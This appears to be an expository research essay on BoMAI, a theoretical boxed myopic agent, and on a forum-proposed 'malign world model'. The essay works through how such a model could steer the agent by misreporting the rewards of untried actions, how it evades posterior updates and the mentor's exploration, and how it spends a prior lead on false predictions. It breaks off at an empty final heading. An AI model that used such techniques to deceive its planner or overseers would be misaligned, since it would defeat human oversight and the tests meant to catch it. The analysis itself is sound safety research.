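# Malign world models: how the most probable predictor could steer a reinforcement learner by misreporting rewards

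## Planning with one learned model of the world

A reinforcement learner is a program that chooses actions to collect reward, a number it receives after each action. Some learners plan with a *world model*, a program that takes the history so far and a proposed action, and returns probabilities for the next observation and the next reward. The learner runs the model on each available action and takes the one with the highest predicted reward. It can then compare that prediction with the reward it actually receives, but it receives no reward to compare for the actions it passed over. The model could be badly wrong about all of those actions, and the learner would get no data showing the errors as long as it kept passing them over.

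Such errors would ordinarily be accidents caused by too little data. A *malign world model* would make them on purpose, choosing its reward reports to bring about outcomes it favours. A commenter described such a model in an online discussion of BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), a theoretical agent that Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter designed to be safe. The discussion began when Cohen (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, asked readers of the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, to find mistakes in the design. BoMAI suits the question well because its designers defined the whole algorithm mathematically, so one can identify the exact step at which a bad model would gain its influence.

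### What the posterior counts

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes BoMAI, an agent that runs in episodes, each with the same number of timesteps. At every timestep it takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history, h, is the full record of actions, observations and rewards. A policy, π, is a rule for choosing actions given the history. A world model, ν, supplies the observations and rewards.

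This definition of a world model allows any program with the right inputs and outputs. The model may use the entire history, so it can represent a world in which an action in the first episode matters in the thousandth. It need not contain anything a person would recognise as a picture of the world, so Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) treat it as a black box in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, the longer journal version of the work.

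The agent does not know which model is correct. It starts with a countable list of candidates and gives each a *prior* probability w(ν), greater than zero, such that all the priors add up to 1. Bayes' rule then converts the priors into *posterior* probabilities, the probabilities of the models after the data:

w(ν | h) = w(ν) · P(h | ν, π) ÷ Σ w(ν′) · P(h | ν′, π)

Here P(h | ν, π) is the probability of the history h if policy π chooses the actions and model ν generates the observations and rewards. The sum runs over every candidate ν′. A model becomes more probable when it assigned the actual history a higher probability than the candidates did on average.

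The policy appears in this formula, and yet, as Cohen and colleagues remark in passing, the result does not depend on it. The reason takes only a couple of lines. Write gₜ for the history before timestep t, and aₜ, oₜ and rₜ for the action, observation and reward at t. The probability of a whole history is a product with two factors for each timestep:

P(h | ν, π) = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | gₜ) · ν(oₜ, rₜ | gₜ, aₜ)

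The first factor is the probability that the policy would choose the action. It has the same value for every world model, so it cancels between the top and the bottom of the fraction. (The policy must give some probability to each action in the history, a condition that Cohen and colleagues spell out in the journal version; otherwise the formula divides zero by zero.) After the cancellation, the posterior is proportional to

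w(ν) · ∏ₜ ν(oₜ, rₜ | gₜ, aₜ)

Each factor in this product is the probability that the model assigned to what actually happened after the action the agent took. The model also assigned probabilities to what would have followed every other action, but those do not appear in the product, so they cannot raise or lower the model's posterior.

The policy still matters indirectly, because it determines which actions enter the history and therefore which predictions are tested against data. Predictions about actions the agent takes are *on-policy*, and those about actions it does not take are *off-policy*.

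The agent can plan by averaging the predictions of all the models, weighting each by its posterior probability. This average is called the *Bayes mixture*. Alternatively, the agent can plan as if the single model with the highest posterior probability were true, as BoMAI does. This model is called the *maximum a posteriori* or *MAP* model.

An agent that plans with only its most probable (MAP) model can act differently from one that plans with the full mixture of models. Suppose an agent can pull a left or a right lever, each of which gives a reward of 0 or 1, and has three candidate models, A, B and C, with priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It pulls the left lever and receives 1. Model A had given this outcome a probability of 0.4, while B and C had each given it 0.8. Multiplying priors by probabilities gives 0.20, 0.24 and 0.16, and dividing by their total of 0.60 gives posteriors of about 0.33,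 0.40 and 0.27, so B is now the MAP model. B also predicts a certain reward of 1 from the right lever, while A and C both predict an average of 0.1. An agent that plans with B pulls the right lever, because B predicts a reward of 1 there and an average of only 0.8 from the left. An agent that plans with the mixture expects 0.46 from the right lever and 0.67 from the left, so it pulls the left. B's prediction about the right lever had no effect on its posterior, because the agent had not yet pulled that lever.

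### A prior over all programs

To learn reliably, the agent needs a list of candidates that contains the truth, or something close to it. An agent that should cope with any task therefore needs an enormous list. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), a preprint with the same title as the 2020 paper, starts from a list with one entry for every Turing machine. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical idealisation of a computer, a finite table of rules for reading and writing symbols on tapes. Here, each machine reads the agent's actions from one tape and random bits from another, uses a third for its working, and writes its output on a fourth. The output it writes between one action and the next is decoded into an observation and a reward. Because of the random bits, the same actions can lead to different outputs, and the chance of each output is the probability that the world model assigns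 to it. The list contains the true world model as long as a computer supplied with random bits could in principle simulate the world, which is a weak condition.

The usual way to spread probability over infinitely many programs is to weight them by length. If a fair coin toss determines each bit of a binary program, a given program of n bits comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ. If no valid program is the beginning of a longer valid one, these probabilities add up to at most 1 and can be rescaled to form a prior. Each additional bit halves a program's probability, so a program 20 bits longer than another starts out about a million times less probable. A prior that covers all programs and gives more weight to shorter ones in this way is called a *universal prior*. The idea goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work of 1964.

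A short program loses its advantage if it predicts poorly. A longer program that assigns twice as much probability to each actual outcome makes up a 20-bit handicap in 20 timesteps. But if two programs assign the same probabilities to everything that follows the agent's actual actions, the ratio of their posterior probabilities always equals the ratio of their priors.

Favouring short programs is arguably arbitrary, since a program's length depends on the programming language. In the forum discussion, Cohen accepted this and argued that nothing can remove the arbitrariness. The probabilities of an infinite list of programs must shrink towards zero along the list, in any ordering. A designer may put half of the probability on the first billion programs instead of the first thousand, but some finite number of programs at the front will always hold half. Choosing a different computable ordering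 amounts to choosing a different reference computer. This argument seems right, and it means that the choice of reference computer can matter a good deal when several programs fit the data equally well.

The published version of BoMAI does not require the coin-tossing prior. Cohen and colleagues let a model's weight vary from one machine to another in any way that gives the prior finite entropy, meaning that the agent's initial uncertainty is finite. They do specify a penalty for the memory a model uses during an episode, to support their safety proof.

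### How BoMAI plans and explores

With these definitions, the loop that Cohen and colleagues give for each episode is short.

1. BoMAI computes the posterior from the whole history up to that point and takes the MAP model.
2. For every possible policy, it computes the total reward that the MAP model predicts for the coming episode if that policy chooses the actions.
3. It selects the policy with the highest predicted total, breaking ties arbitrarily.
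4. It decides at random, with a probability explained below, whether this will be an exploratory episode. If not, it follows the selected policy until the episode ends. If so, a human *mentor* chooses all the actions instead.
5. The new actions, observations and rewards join the history, and the next episode begins at step 1.

In symbols, steps 2 and 3 choose the policy π that maximises

V(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ]

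where m is the number of timesteps in the episode and the expectation E assumes that π picks the actions and the MAP model generates everything else. Rewards in later episodes do not enter the sum. The agent makes no provision for them, and this is the "myopic" part of its name.

BoMAI selects a policy that specifies a response to anything that might happen during the episode. It computes this policy using only the MAP model, so a model with a posterior of 0.40 determines the policy as fully as one with a posterior of 0.99, and the second most probable model has no influence. The calculation also relies on off-policy predictions. To find the best policy, BoMAI must compare it with all the others, and the model's predictions for nearly all of those have never been tested against data.

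The mentor is the one source of actions that the MAP model does not control. BoMAI keeps a second set of beliefs, about what policy the mentor follows, and updates them only in exploratory episodes, when it can watch the mentor at work. It hands over control when it expects to learn enough from doing so. The measure is *expected information gain*. BoMAI considers the ways an exploratory episode might go, weighted by its present beliefs, and for each of them works out how far its beliefs would move. The beliefs in question are about pairs, each consisting of a world model and a mentor policy. The size of the movement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance from one probability distribution to another: for each pair, take the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, multiply by the new probability, and add up the results. The probability of exploring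 is then

p = min{1, η · IG}

where IG is the expected information gain and η is a positive constant that the designer sets.

Suppose BoMAI assigns equal probability to two pairs and expects an episode with the mentor to raise the probability of one or the other to 90 per cent. The gain is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. The probability that the mentor takes over is therefore 37 per cent with η = 1 and 74 per cent with η = 2. With η = 3 the product exceeds 1, so the probability is capped at 1.

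A human mentor does the exploring because the automatic alternatives look worse. Cohen and colleagues point out that random exploration can work in simple and repetitive settings but fails in general environments. In the forum, Cohen described the trouble with a cleverer automatic explorer as insatiable curiosity: an agent out to learn everything would have to try killing everyone, just to rule out that doing so works as some odd cheat code. Exploration by a person is about as safe as that person, but it covers only the sorts of things a person would do. An action that neither the mentor nor the MAP model's plan ever selects stays off-policy permanently.

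The mentor's role also shrinks over time. Cohen and colleagues prove that the squared exploration probabilities, summed over all episodes, have a finite expected total. BoMAI explores only when it expects to learn something, and an agent that starts with finite uncertainty has only a finite amount to learn. The exploration probability therefore goes to zero, though not necessarily smoothly. The mentor may still never stop altogether. If the probability in the i-th episode were 1/i, for instance, the squares would have a finite sum. Exploratory episodes would become very rare, but their expected number would grow without limit.

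### The sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter were concerned with a different danger when they designed this setup. A capable enough reinforcement learner could get its reward without doing its task, by seizing control of whatever delivers the reward and neutralising anyone who might interfere. The journal version illustrates this with AIXI, an earlier theoretical agent of Hutter's that also considers every computable world. AIXI would eventually become confident, correctly, that its reward depends on which key somebody presses on a certain computer. Cohen and colleagues argue that if some course of action would let AIXI take over the world and keep the right key pressed, it would find and follow that course.

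BoMAI's setup is meant to make such a plan pointless. The computer is in a sealed room with a human operator, who is not the mentor. The operator reads the agent's actions as text on a screen and types in the observations and rewards. The button that opens the door ends the episode before the door moves, and any remaining timesteps get a reward of 0. The agent can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then the episode's rewards are fixed. An agent that maximizes only the current episode's reward therefore has nothing to gain from power outside the room.

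That argument is about how the room works, but BoMAI acts on what its MAP model predicts. Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem with two possible models. In one, the reward is the number that the operator types. In the other, it is the number in a certain memory cell of the computer, which somebody outside could tamper with after the door opens. If nobody has ever tampered with the cell, both models fit the data equally well. But the second would give BoMAI a reason to influence people outside the room, perhaps by tricking the operator into setting off the tampering. Cohen and colleagues therefore call a model *benign* if its rewards do not depend on how the current episode's actions affect the outside world, and their safety proof aims to show that the MAP model will eventually be benign.

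The word "benign" is easy to misread. In the forum discussion, Wei Dai objected that an agent with a benign model in this sense would still manipulate its operator into giving maximum reward if it could, and Cohen awarded him $20 for the point. "Benign" describes what a model's rewards depend on, whereas a "malign" world model picks its reward reports to serve its own ends, so the two terms are not simply opposites.

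Nobody could run BoMAI. Cohen and colleagues call it "not remotely tractable" because, for its candidate models to include the true one, it must simulate the entire world and a vast number of alternatives. Planning is also intractable. One forum commenter put the number of model evaluations at 2 to the power of the episode length, which is about 10³⁰ for an episode of 100 timesteps. The designers wanted an algorithm they could prove things about. They argue that without a well-defined algorithm, work on the safety of future AI would be hand-waving, and they hope engineers could later carry the safety features over to practical systems. They prove that BoMAI eventually collects reward at least as well as its mentor, and that its MAP model eventually predicts accurately for both its own policy and the mentor's. In its original form, the malign-model problem therefore concerns an algorithm that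 will never run, and whether it applies to real systems needs a separate argument.

### The discussion of 2019

Cohen's post dates from early 2019. He promised to award prizes for comments by 1 April, and a newsletter of 28 April 2019 linked to the post. He wrote that he did not yet feel comfortable putting the paper where others could cite it, and he opened a separate comment thread for each of the four assumptions behind the proof. Eight comments won prizes totaling $365. The comment that describes the malign model did not win one. It is in the thread on the second assumption, which concerned models that carry out useless computation.

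The commenter in that thread was attacking an earlier version of the proof than the one in the published paper. The post records two rounds of changes. By 30 May 2019, the prior over models depended on a machine's number of states instead of the length of its description, and Cohen was content for people to cite the paper. By 17 February 2020, when the conference version was out, he had replaced the prior again, dropped the assumption about useless computation, and based the safety argument on the memory that models need. Both revisions kept the part of BoMAI that the attack exploits, which is that the agent plans each of its own episodes with the MAP model alone.

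## How a model steers the agent by misreporting untried rewards

False predictions about actions that nobody takes do not change a model's posterior. In the 2019 discussion, Cohen suggested that his proof avoided this problem because BoMAI's off-policy predictions would approach benign ones "without ever being tested". A commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* replied by describing a world model whose off-policy predictions could stay arbitrarily bad, and thought it "not implausible" that BoMAI would keep planning with that model forever.

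### The construction

The simplest case has one action per episode, and each action always earns the same reward. Some of the actions are ones the mentor might take. The commenter's model can identify those, and it can work out the true reward of every action, including the ones nobody has tried. It also contains a ranking of things that could happen in the outside world. To say that the model "favours" an action means only that the action's consequences come high in this ranking. (Why a predictor would contain such a ranking is a separate question.)

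The model first settles on a favoured action. It goes through the untried actions whose true reward is at least as high as that of the mentor's best action, and selects the one whose consequences rank highest. When the planner runs the model on some action, the model then follows these steps:

1. It simulates the action to find the true observation and reward.
2. If the mentor might take the action, it outputs what it found.
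3. If the action is the favoured one, it also outputs what it found.
4. For any other action, it outputs a low reward, such as 0.

The comment allows a little more than this. In step 4 the model may output any reward, provided that the action with the highest reported reward really earns it. The comment seems to need a small correction, though. BoMAI breaks ties arbitrarily, so the favoured action is certain to win only if it earns strictly more than the mentor's best.

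The planner works correctly throughout. It compares all the actions, takes the one with the highest predicted reward, and receives that reward. If rewards are partly random, the model outputs the true probabilities in steps 2 and 3, and the planner compares average rewards.

### An example with seven actions

Suppose the mentor might take M1, M2 or M3, while nobody has ever tried A, B, C or D. The malign model favours C.

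| Action | Who has tried it | True reward | Malign model's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | mentor | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| M2 | mentor | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| M3 | mentor | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| A | nobody | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | nobody | 0.8 | 0 |
| C | nobody | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| D | nobody | 0.3 | 0 |

An agent with an accurate model would take A and receive 0.9. With the malign model, it takes C and receives the 0.65 it expects. It loses 0.25 in every episode it controls, or 250 over a thousand such episodes, and it never learns of the loss.

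The ratio of the two models' posteriors stays constant. Both models gave probability 1 to the reward that followed C. If the mentor takes M2 in an exploratory episode and receives 0.5, both models give probability 1 to that as well. If the malign model's prior was 1.5 times the honest model's, its posterior is still 1.5 times the honest model's after a million episodes.

Only two of the false reports are needed to steer the agent to C. A and B have higher true rewards than C, so the model has to understate them. D's true reward of 0.3 is lower than C's, so the model could have reported it accurately. A model steering the agent to B would need to misreport only A, and one steering it to A could report every reward accurately.

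BoMAI's exploration rule does not expose the false reports either, because the two models make identical predictions about M1, M2 and M3. The ratio of the models' probabilities stays the same whichever of these actions the mentor takes, so their disagreement about A and B adds nothing to the expected information gain. It could add something early on, when BoMAI is unsure of the mentor's policy and may give some probability to a mentor who takes A, but that probability shrinks as BoMAI observes the mentor taking other actions.

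Telling the agent about A might not help either. Suppose the operator types, as an observation, that A would have earned 0.9. A model keeps its posterior only if it gave that sentence a reasonable probability, which the malign model can do because it simulates the operator. A world model can be any program with the right inputs and outputs, so the malign model can predict the operator's remark about A and still output a reward of 0 when the planner runs it on A.

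The agent still meets its guarantee of doing at least as well as the mentor. If the mentor chooses M1, M2 and M3 equally often, it averages a reward of 0.5, while the agent gets 0.65. Someone who checked the agent's results against the guarantee would find that it had done better than guaranteed.

### Why D is out of reach

The method cannot make the agent take D. If the model reports D's true reward of 0.3, the agent prefers any of the mentor's three actions. To make the agent choose D, the model would have to raise its report for D above 0.6 or lower its reports for M1, M2 and M3 below 0.3.

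If the model raises its report for D, the agent takes D and receives 0.3, which contradicts the report. The model's output depends only on the history and the action, so Bayes' rule compares the outcome with the same prediction the planner used. If the model instead lowers its reports for the mentor's actions, the mentor's next exploratory episode contradicts those reports. Both misreports concern actions that the agent or the mentor takes, so both lower the model's posterior probability.

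Wei Dai raised a different attack in the same discussion, one that does reduce the malign model's probability. In his scenario, a simulated alien superintelligence predicts the operator accurately for a long time and then makes BoMAI output something that manipulates the operator. Another participant replied that the aliens' model loses some probability each time it makes the agent do something weird, so it can cause trouble only a finite number of times. The misreporting model has no such limit, because it predicts the consequences of C correctly every time and so can have the agent take C in every episode.

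The agent therefore never earns less by this method than the mentor's best action would have earned. This bound doesn't limit the harm, because the operator types the reward before leaving the room, while the model's ranking concerns what happens afterwards. Cohen suggested using BoMAI by sending in an eminent cancer researcher to ask for a research proposal, which the researcher would then leave and test. Many proposals might impress the researcher about equally but have very different results in the laboratory. A model that steered the agent from one impressive proposal to another might lower its reward by only 0.01, or not change it.

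The sealed room does not prevent this steering. It removes the agent's own incentive to influence the outside world, and the agent in the example acts only for its reward of 0.65, which it receives. But the operator still remembers the agent's answers after leaving the room. Cohen accepted that nobody could rule out side effects of this kind, "since these side effects are the only reason it's useful". He took some comfort from the fact that the agent does not select its actions for their side effects. A malign model does select them for their side effects, by misreporting the rewards of untried actions.

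### Episodes of several steps

Longer episodes give the model many more untried rewards to misreport. With 10 possible actions at each of 5 steps, there are 10⁵, or 100,000, sequences. Each episode tries one of them, so 1,000 episodes test at most 1 per cent.

The true share would be far lower, because BoMAI tends to repeat itself. If the world responds the same way each time, BoMAI follows the same plan in every episode it controls. If the mentor takes over in 50 of the 1,000 episodes and never repeats a sequence, the data cover at most 51 sequences, or about 0.05 per cent.

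Policies far outnumber sequences. If one of two observations can follow each action, a five-step policy must specify an action in 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 situations. With 10 actions available in each, BoMAI has 10³¹ policies to compare.

Counting whole sequences exaggerates the model's freedom, because the model outputs a reward after every step and sequences share their beginnings. With 10 possible actions at each step, there are only 1,000 three-step beginnings, so 1,000 sufficiently varied episodes could test them all. The model can misreport rewards only from the first step at which a plan departs from every path that the mentor or the agent takes.

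A model can steer the agent by misreporting only untried rewards. Suppose the mentor's best plan earns 0.6 at each of five steps, for a total of 3.0. Two other plans begin with the same three actions, which earn 1.8, and then differ. Plan X earns 1.0 at each of the last two steps, for a total of 3.8, and plan Y earns 0.7 at each, for a total of 3.2. A malign model that favours Y reports Y's rewards truthfully. For X, it reports the true 1.8 for the first three steps and zero for each of the last two. The agent compares 3.0 for the mentor's plan, 1.8 for X and 3.2 for Y, and follows Y.

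The same trick works wherever a plan leaves the mentor's paths. Rewards are never negative, so what a plan has earned by that point cannot exceed the most the mentor could earn in a full episode. If the model reports zeros from then on, the plan's reported total cannot exceed that amount either. Y earns more than that, so it beats every plan the model treats this way. A plan that starts like Y and then departs from it loses to Y for the same reason. So, at least when the world is deterministic, the limit is the same as in the single-action case: the model can steer the agent to any plan whose total reward is higher than the mentor's best.

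### How much freedom the model has

In the seven-action example, three untried actions beat the mentor's best, so the model can pick among three. If 2 per cent of the 100,000 sequences beat the mentor's best, it can pick among 2,000, and each episode's choice carries as much information as the answers to about 11 yes-or-no questions. The number of better options matters more here than how much better they are. Two thousand sequences that barely beat the mentor's best would serve the model as well as 2,000 that beat it by a wide margin, and the smaller gap would be harder to notice. The options' effects outside the room also matter, because 2,000 wordings of the same advice would give the model little to choose between.

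This is awkward for BoMAI's designers, because the agent is only worth building if many options are better than the mentor's. Cohen and colleagues expect its reward to become "vastly superhuman", arguing that no person learns everything they could from what they observe. They say that, given enough data relevant to cancer, BoMAI could propose groundbreaking research even if its mentor were not particularly good at studying cancer. If they are right, a very large number of answers must be better than anything the mentor would write. BoMAI's actions are strings of text, and with 26 letters and a space there are about 10¹⁴³ strings of 100 characters. The best string might well be a wonderful research proposal, but a malign model could get the agent to output any other string that the operator would rate above the mentor's best.

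The model has less room to misreport rewards if the mentor is better or tries a wider range of actions. If the mentor in the seven-action example also took A now and then, the model would have to report A's true reward of 0.9. Neither B nor C could then win, and the attack would fail. This works even if the mentor doesn't know that A is good. But a human mentor tries the kinds of actions that humans try, and people presumably want a superhuman agent to take other kinds.

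### What the attack requires

The construction works only if five conditions hold together.

1. The list of candidate models contains such a program. BoMAI's list includes a world model for every Turing machine, so it contains this one if any computer program could do what the comment describes.
2. The program ranks first. Second place is worth nothing, because BoMAI plans with the MAP model alone. The data cannot lift the malign model above an accurate honest one, so it needs a higher prior than every model that predicts the tested outcomes as well as it does. Cohen's main reply was that his prior prevents this.
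3. The program foresees the effects of actions. It must predict C's reward accurately, or the data will count against it, and it must know roughly which actions the mentor might take. If it is unsure about the mentor, it can be truthful about more actions than necessary, but each extra truthful report about a high-reward action raises the floor and costs it options. It must also predict what C, B and A would lead to outside the room, since otherwise it has no basis for preferring one to another.
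4. The planner trusts the program's reports. BoMAI gives the prediction of 0 for A, which nobody has ever checked, exactly the same standing as the prediction of 0.6 for M3, which the mentor may have confirmed a hundred times.
5. Exploration leaves the relevant actions untried. In the example these are A and B, the actions better than C. It makes no difference how often the mentor repeats M1, M2 and M3.

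BoMAI's broad list of candidates and its reliance on the MAP model and a human mentor settle some of these. Whether a program with this much foresight could rank first remains open, and the 2019 discussion of the comment was mostly about that.

### Mistakes, misconceptions and aims

An agent that keeps taking C when A is better may have an honest model that is wrong about A. Suppose an honest model has data only on M1, M2 and M3, extrapolates badly, and predicts 0 for both A and B. The agent then behaves just as it does with the malign model, and its history is identical. Another participant in the discussion made the general point that bad models can match the intended model on-policy and still do harm by assigning lower rewards off-policy.

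Accidental underestimates of an untried action's reward also tend to persist. The agent avoids an action its model underrates, so it doesn't collect the data that would correct the mistake, whereas if the model overrates an action enough, the agent tries it and the data correct the model. A long-running agent can therefore accumulate many overly pessimistic beliefs even without a malign model.

The malign model's false reports depend on how it ranks the actions' consequences in the world, while the honest model's mistakes have nothing to do with those consequences. If events outside the room made the malign model rank B's consequences above C's, it would start to report B's true reward of 0.8 and would need to understate only A's. The honest model would go on underrating B.

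A model can also misidentify the reward, like the one that equates it with the number in the computer's memory cell. That model has no goals, but it gives the agent a bad incentive. The malign model instead distorts the agent's choice of action without changing its incentives. The commenter drew the same distinction in reply to Cohen, who seemed to be thinking about bad incentives for BoMAI, whereas the commenter supposed that the world model itself had malicious goals.

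Cohen thought that his framework covered both. He pointed out that the comment describes a set of world models, one for each way of choosing which action to present as the best. If a model chooses based on effects outside the room, its reported rewards depend on those effects, and it isn't benign in his technical sense. Otherwise, it is benign. The commenter had at first objected that the false reports are all zeros, which don't depend on anything in the outside world, but withdrew the objection after reading Cohen's argument.

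Cohen seems to be right about this, because whether the malign model reports 0 or 0.9 for A depends on how A's consequences outside the room rank. Oddly, though, a model would count as benign under his classification if it applied the same four steps but selected whichever qualifying action came last in the alphabet, because alphabetical order does not depend on anything the agent does. In the seven-action example, this model would select C, report 0 for A and B, and reduce the agent's reward by the same 0.25 in every episode. So even a fully successful safety proof would not rule out a MAP model that misreports the rewards of most of the agent's options. It would eventually rule out models whose misreports depend on consequences outside the room, but only if the prior penalises those models enough.

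## Which false predictions the data can expose

In the seven-action example, nobody ever takes A, so no data would contradict the malign model's prediction that A earns 0. If the model overstated the reward of D, which really earns 0.3, or understated the rewards of the mentor's actions, M1, M2 and M3, the agent would eventually receive evidence against the model.

However, evidence against a model does not necessarily make BoMAI stop using it. BoMAI plans with whichever model has the highest posterior, so a model whose prior is far enough above the others' can make several false on-policy predictions and still determine what the agent does. How many it can make depends on how much each one lowers its posterior relative to the others'.

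### Counting losses in bits

Suppose a model gave the latest outcome probability p, while a rival model gave it probability 1. The ratio of the model's posterior to the rival's is then multiplied by p, so the model loses log₂(1/p) bits against its rival. The loss is 1 bit if p was 1/2, 2 bits if p was 1/4, and about 0.15 bits if p was 0.9. If p was 0, the loss is infinite and the model's posterior stays at 0 whatever happens later.

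Bits also measure a model's head start. A model whose prior probability is about a million times the honest model's starts 20 bits ahead, because 2²⁰ is about a million. Whether any malign model could start that far ahead depends on the prior, but assuming that one does makes it easy to see how much of its lead false predictions would lose.

When outcomes are random, a false model sometimes gains bits on the true one by luck. Hutter (2009), in *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation*, bounds this luck using the ratio of the probability that the false model gave the history so far to the probability that the true model gave it. The chance that this ratio reaches c or more infinitely often is at most 1/c. So a false model that starts 20 bits behind the true one has less than a one-in-a-million chance of catching up infinitely often. False predictions are therefore an unreliable way for a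 model to gain a lead, but a model that already has one can make some false predictions and stay ahead.

### Spending a lead on false reports

A model can spread its losses by hedging. Neither the BoMAI paper nor the forum discussion works through an example of this, so the numbers below are new calculations from the definitions.

Suppose the malign model favours D and predicts that D will earn either 1 or 0.3, each with probability 1/2. The average, 0.65, beats the 0.6 that M3 earns. The model reports 0 for A, B and C, since A and B would otherwise win and C would tie. The agent takes D and receives 0.3. The malign model gave this outcome a probability of 1/2 and the honest model gave it 1, so the malign model loses 1 bit of its lead. If it started 20 bits ahead, it can do this 20 times before the honest model draws level. BoMAI breaks ties arbitrarily, so the malign model might be able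 to do it once more.

The model can make a few more false predictions by giving the false reward only as much probability as it needs. If an action actually earns r and the mentor's best action earns b, the model has to give the maximum reward of 1 a probability just above (b − r)/(1 − r). It then loses slightly more than log₂((1 − r)/(1 − b)) bits on each false prediction.

| True reward of the promoted action | Mentor's best reward | Bits lost per use | Uses from a 20-bit lead |
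|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 1.32 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.81 | 25 |
| 0.59 | 0.6 | 0.036 | about 560 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.81 | 8 |

A model can promote an action that is nearly as good as the mentor's best by putting very little of its probability on a reward that does not arrive. It has to put more probability on that reward if the mentor is better.

When the real rewards are random, the malign model loses fewer bits on average for a false prediction. Suppose D gives a reward of 1 three times in ten and 0 otherwise, so that its average is still 0.3, and the malign model predicts a reward of 1 with probability 0.65. The malign model loses 1 bit against the honest model when the reward is 0 and gains about 1.1 bits when it is 1. Its average loss is about 0.37 bits per use of D, so a lead of 20 bits lasts for about 55 uses instead of 20.

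### False reports about the mentor's actions

The model can also get the agent to take D by predicting D's reward correctly and predicting 0 for every other action, including M1, M2 and M3. The agent takes D and receives the 0.3 it expected, so the model loses no bits. Once the mentor acts, the model's posterior probability falls to 0, because it gave probability 0 to the reward the mentor receives.

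Exposing the malign model could take a long time, because BoMAI calls the mentor only when it expects to learn something. Suppose that only the honest and the malign model have appreciable posterior probability, that the malign one is 20 bits ahead (odds of about a million to one), and that BoMAI already knows the mentor's policy. Any action by the mentor would show which model is right, so the expected information gain equals BoMAI's current uncertainty between the two, about 0.000014. If the exploration constant η is 1, the mentor takes over about once in 70,000 episodes. In the other episodes, the agent takes D and earns 0.3, well below the mentor's average of 0.5.

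With a lead of 10 bits, the average wait is only about 130 episodes. The more confident BoMAI is in the wrong model, the longer it waits for the test that would refute it. These waits are also calculated from the definitions, and they are probably overestimates, because BoMAI would usually be uncertain about other things too, which would bring the mentor in sooner. A designer could also cut the wait from 70,000 episodes to about 70 by setting η to 1,000. The model would also have to predict the mentor's actions correctly during the early exploratory episodes and start misreporting them only later, which is possible because a world model may use the entire history.

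In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued more generally that a bad model can't discourage exploration if it approximately agrees with the intended model about everything that might happen during exploration, and that if it disagrees, exploration will eventually test it. This seems right for BoMAI. The agent computes its exploration probability from all the models together, so the MAP model can't prevent exploration by predicting that the mentor has nothing to teach.

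But Christiano's argument covers only what might happen during exploration, so it does not protect against false reports about actions A and B, which the mentor never takes.

### What BoMAI's theorems guarantee

Cohen and colleagues prove four theorems about BoMAI's performance. All four assume that the agent's list of world models includes the true one, that its list of possible mentor policies includes the mentor's, and that the priors over both lists have finite entropy.

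**Theorem 1** is the limit on exploration: the squared exploration probabilities have a finite expected sum. In any episode, the agent can expect to learn at least the gain from exploring multiplied by the probability that it explores. Since that probability is itself proportional to the gain (up to the cap at 1), the expected learning is at least proportional to the probability squared. The total amount to learn is finite, so the sum of the squares must be finite too. The proof gives an explicit ceiling on their expected sum:

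η · Ent(w) ÷ (w(πʰ) · w(μ))

Ent(w) is the entropy of the prior, and w(πʰ) and w(μ) are the prior probabilities of the true mentor policy and the true world model. If each probability is one in a million, the ceiling is a trillion times η · Ent(w), which is finite but too large to be very informative about any realistic period.

The MAP model's predictions become accurate for episodes in which the mentor acts (Theorem 2). Each possible record of the coming episode has a true probability under the mentor's policy and a probability that the MAP model assigns to it. The largest difference between the two, across all possible records, goes to zero with probability 1.

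To prove this, Cohen and colleagues suppose that some record's probability is off by at least ε. BoMAI's overall beliefs must then give that record at least some fixed positive probability, because the true model's posterior does not approach zero and the MAP model's is at least as high. Seeing the record would also shift the posterior by at least some fixed amount. So while the error lasts, the expected information gain and the exploration probability both stay above some positive value. But the exploration probability goes to zero by Theorem 1, so errors of at least ε can occur only finitely often.

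The proof guarantees only a very low minimum probability of exploration. This minimum is ½ · η · z³ · ε · (1 − √(1 − ε))², or 1 if that is smaller, where z is the lowest posterior that the true pair of world model and mentor policy ever has. With η = 1, z = 0.01 and an error ε of 0.1, it is about one exploratory episode in 7.6 billion. The agent could explore far more often than this. Cohen and colleagues add that the agent cannot determine how its expected information gain limits its prediction error.

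**Theorem 3** is the same claim about the agent's own policy. The proof uses a hypothetical outside observer who predicts BoMAI's entire history. The observer's candidates are BoMAI's world models, each combined with BoMAI's actual behaviour, and its most probable candidate always contains BoMAI's MAP model. The observer's predictions approach the truth by Hutter's main theorem. Exploration becomes rare, so the agent eventually has at least an even chance of following its own plan in each episode. From then on, its error about that plan is at most twice the observer's.

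In the limit, the agent's expected reward is at least the mentor's (Theorem 4). The MAP model eventually gives nearly correct values for both the mentor's policy and the agent's (Theorems 2 and 3). The agent selects the policy with the highest predicted value, so the predicted value of its own policy is at least that of the mentor's. Because both predictions are nearly correct, the agent's actual expected reward can't be much lower than the mentor's.

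The malign model that steers the agent to C is consistent with all four theorems. Theorem 1 holds whichever model ranks first. The model predicts the rewards of M1, M2 and M3 exactly, as Theorem 2 requires in the limit. It also correctly predicts that the agent will receive 0.65 for C, as Theorem 3 requires. Theorem 4 holds because the agent earns more than the mentor. The model meets these conditions from the first episode, so more data of the same kind would not change this. Each theorem concerns a policy that the agent or the mentor follows, and neither takes A or B.

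Hutter warned about this kind of gap in 2009. One corollary of his theorem is that, for any fixed policy, the MAP model's estimate of future reward converges to the true value. He called this result "weaker than it may appear", because an agent that follows the policy with the highest estimated value often does not explore properly. The agent can therefore estimate the value of its own policy accurately and still be wrong about whether another policy is better.

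### Many wrong models in succession

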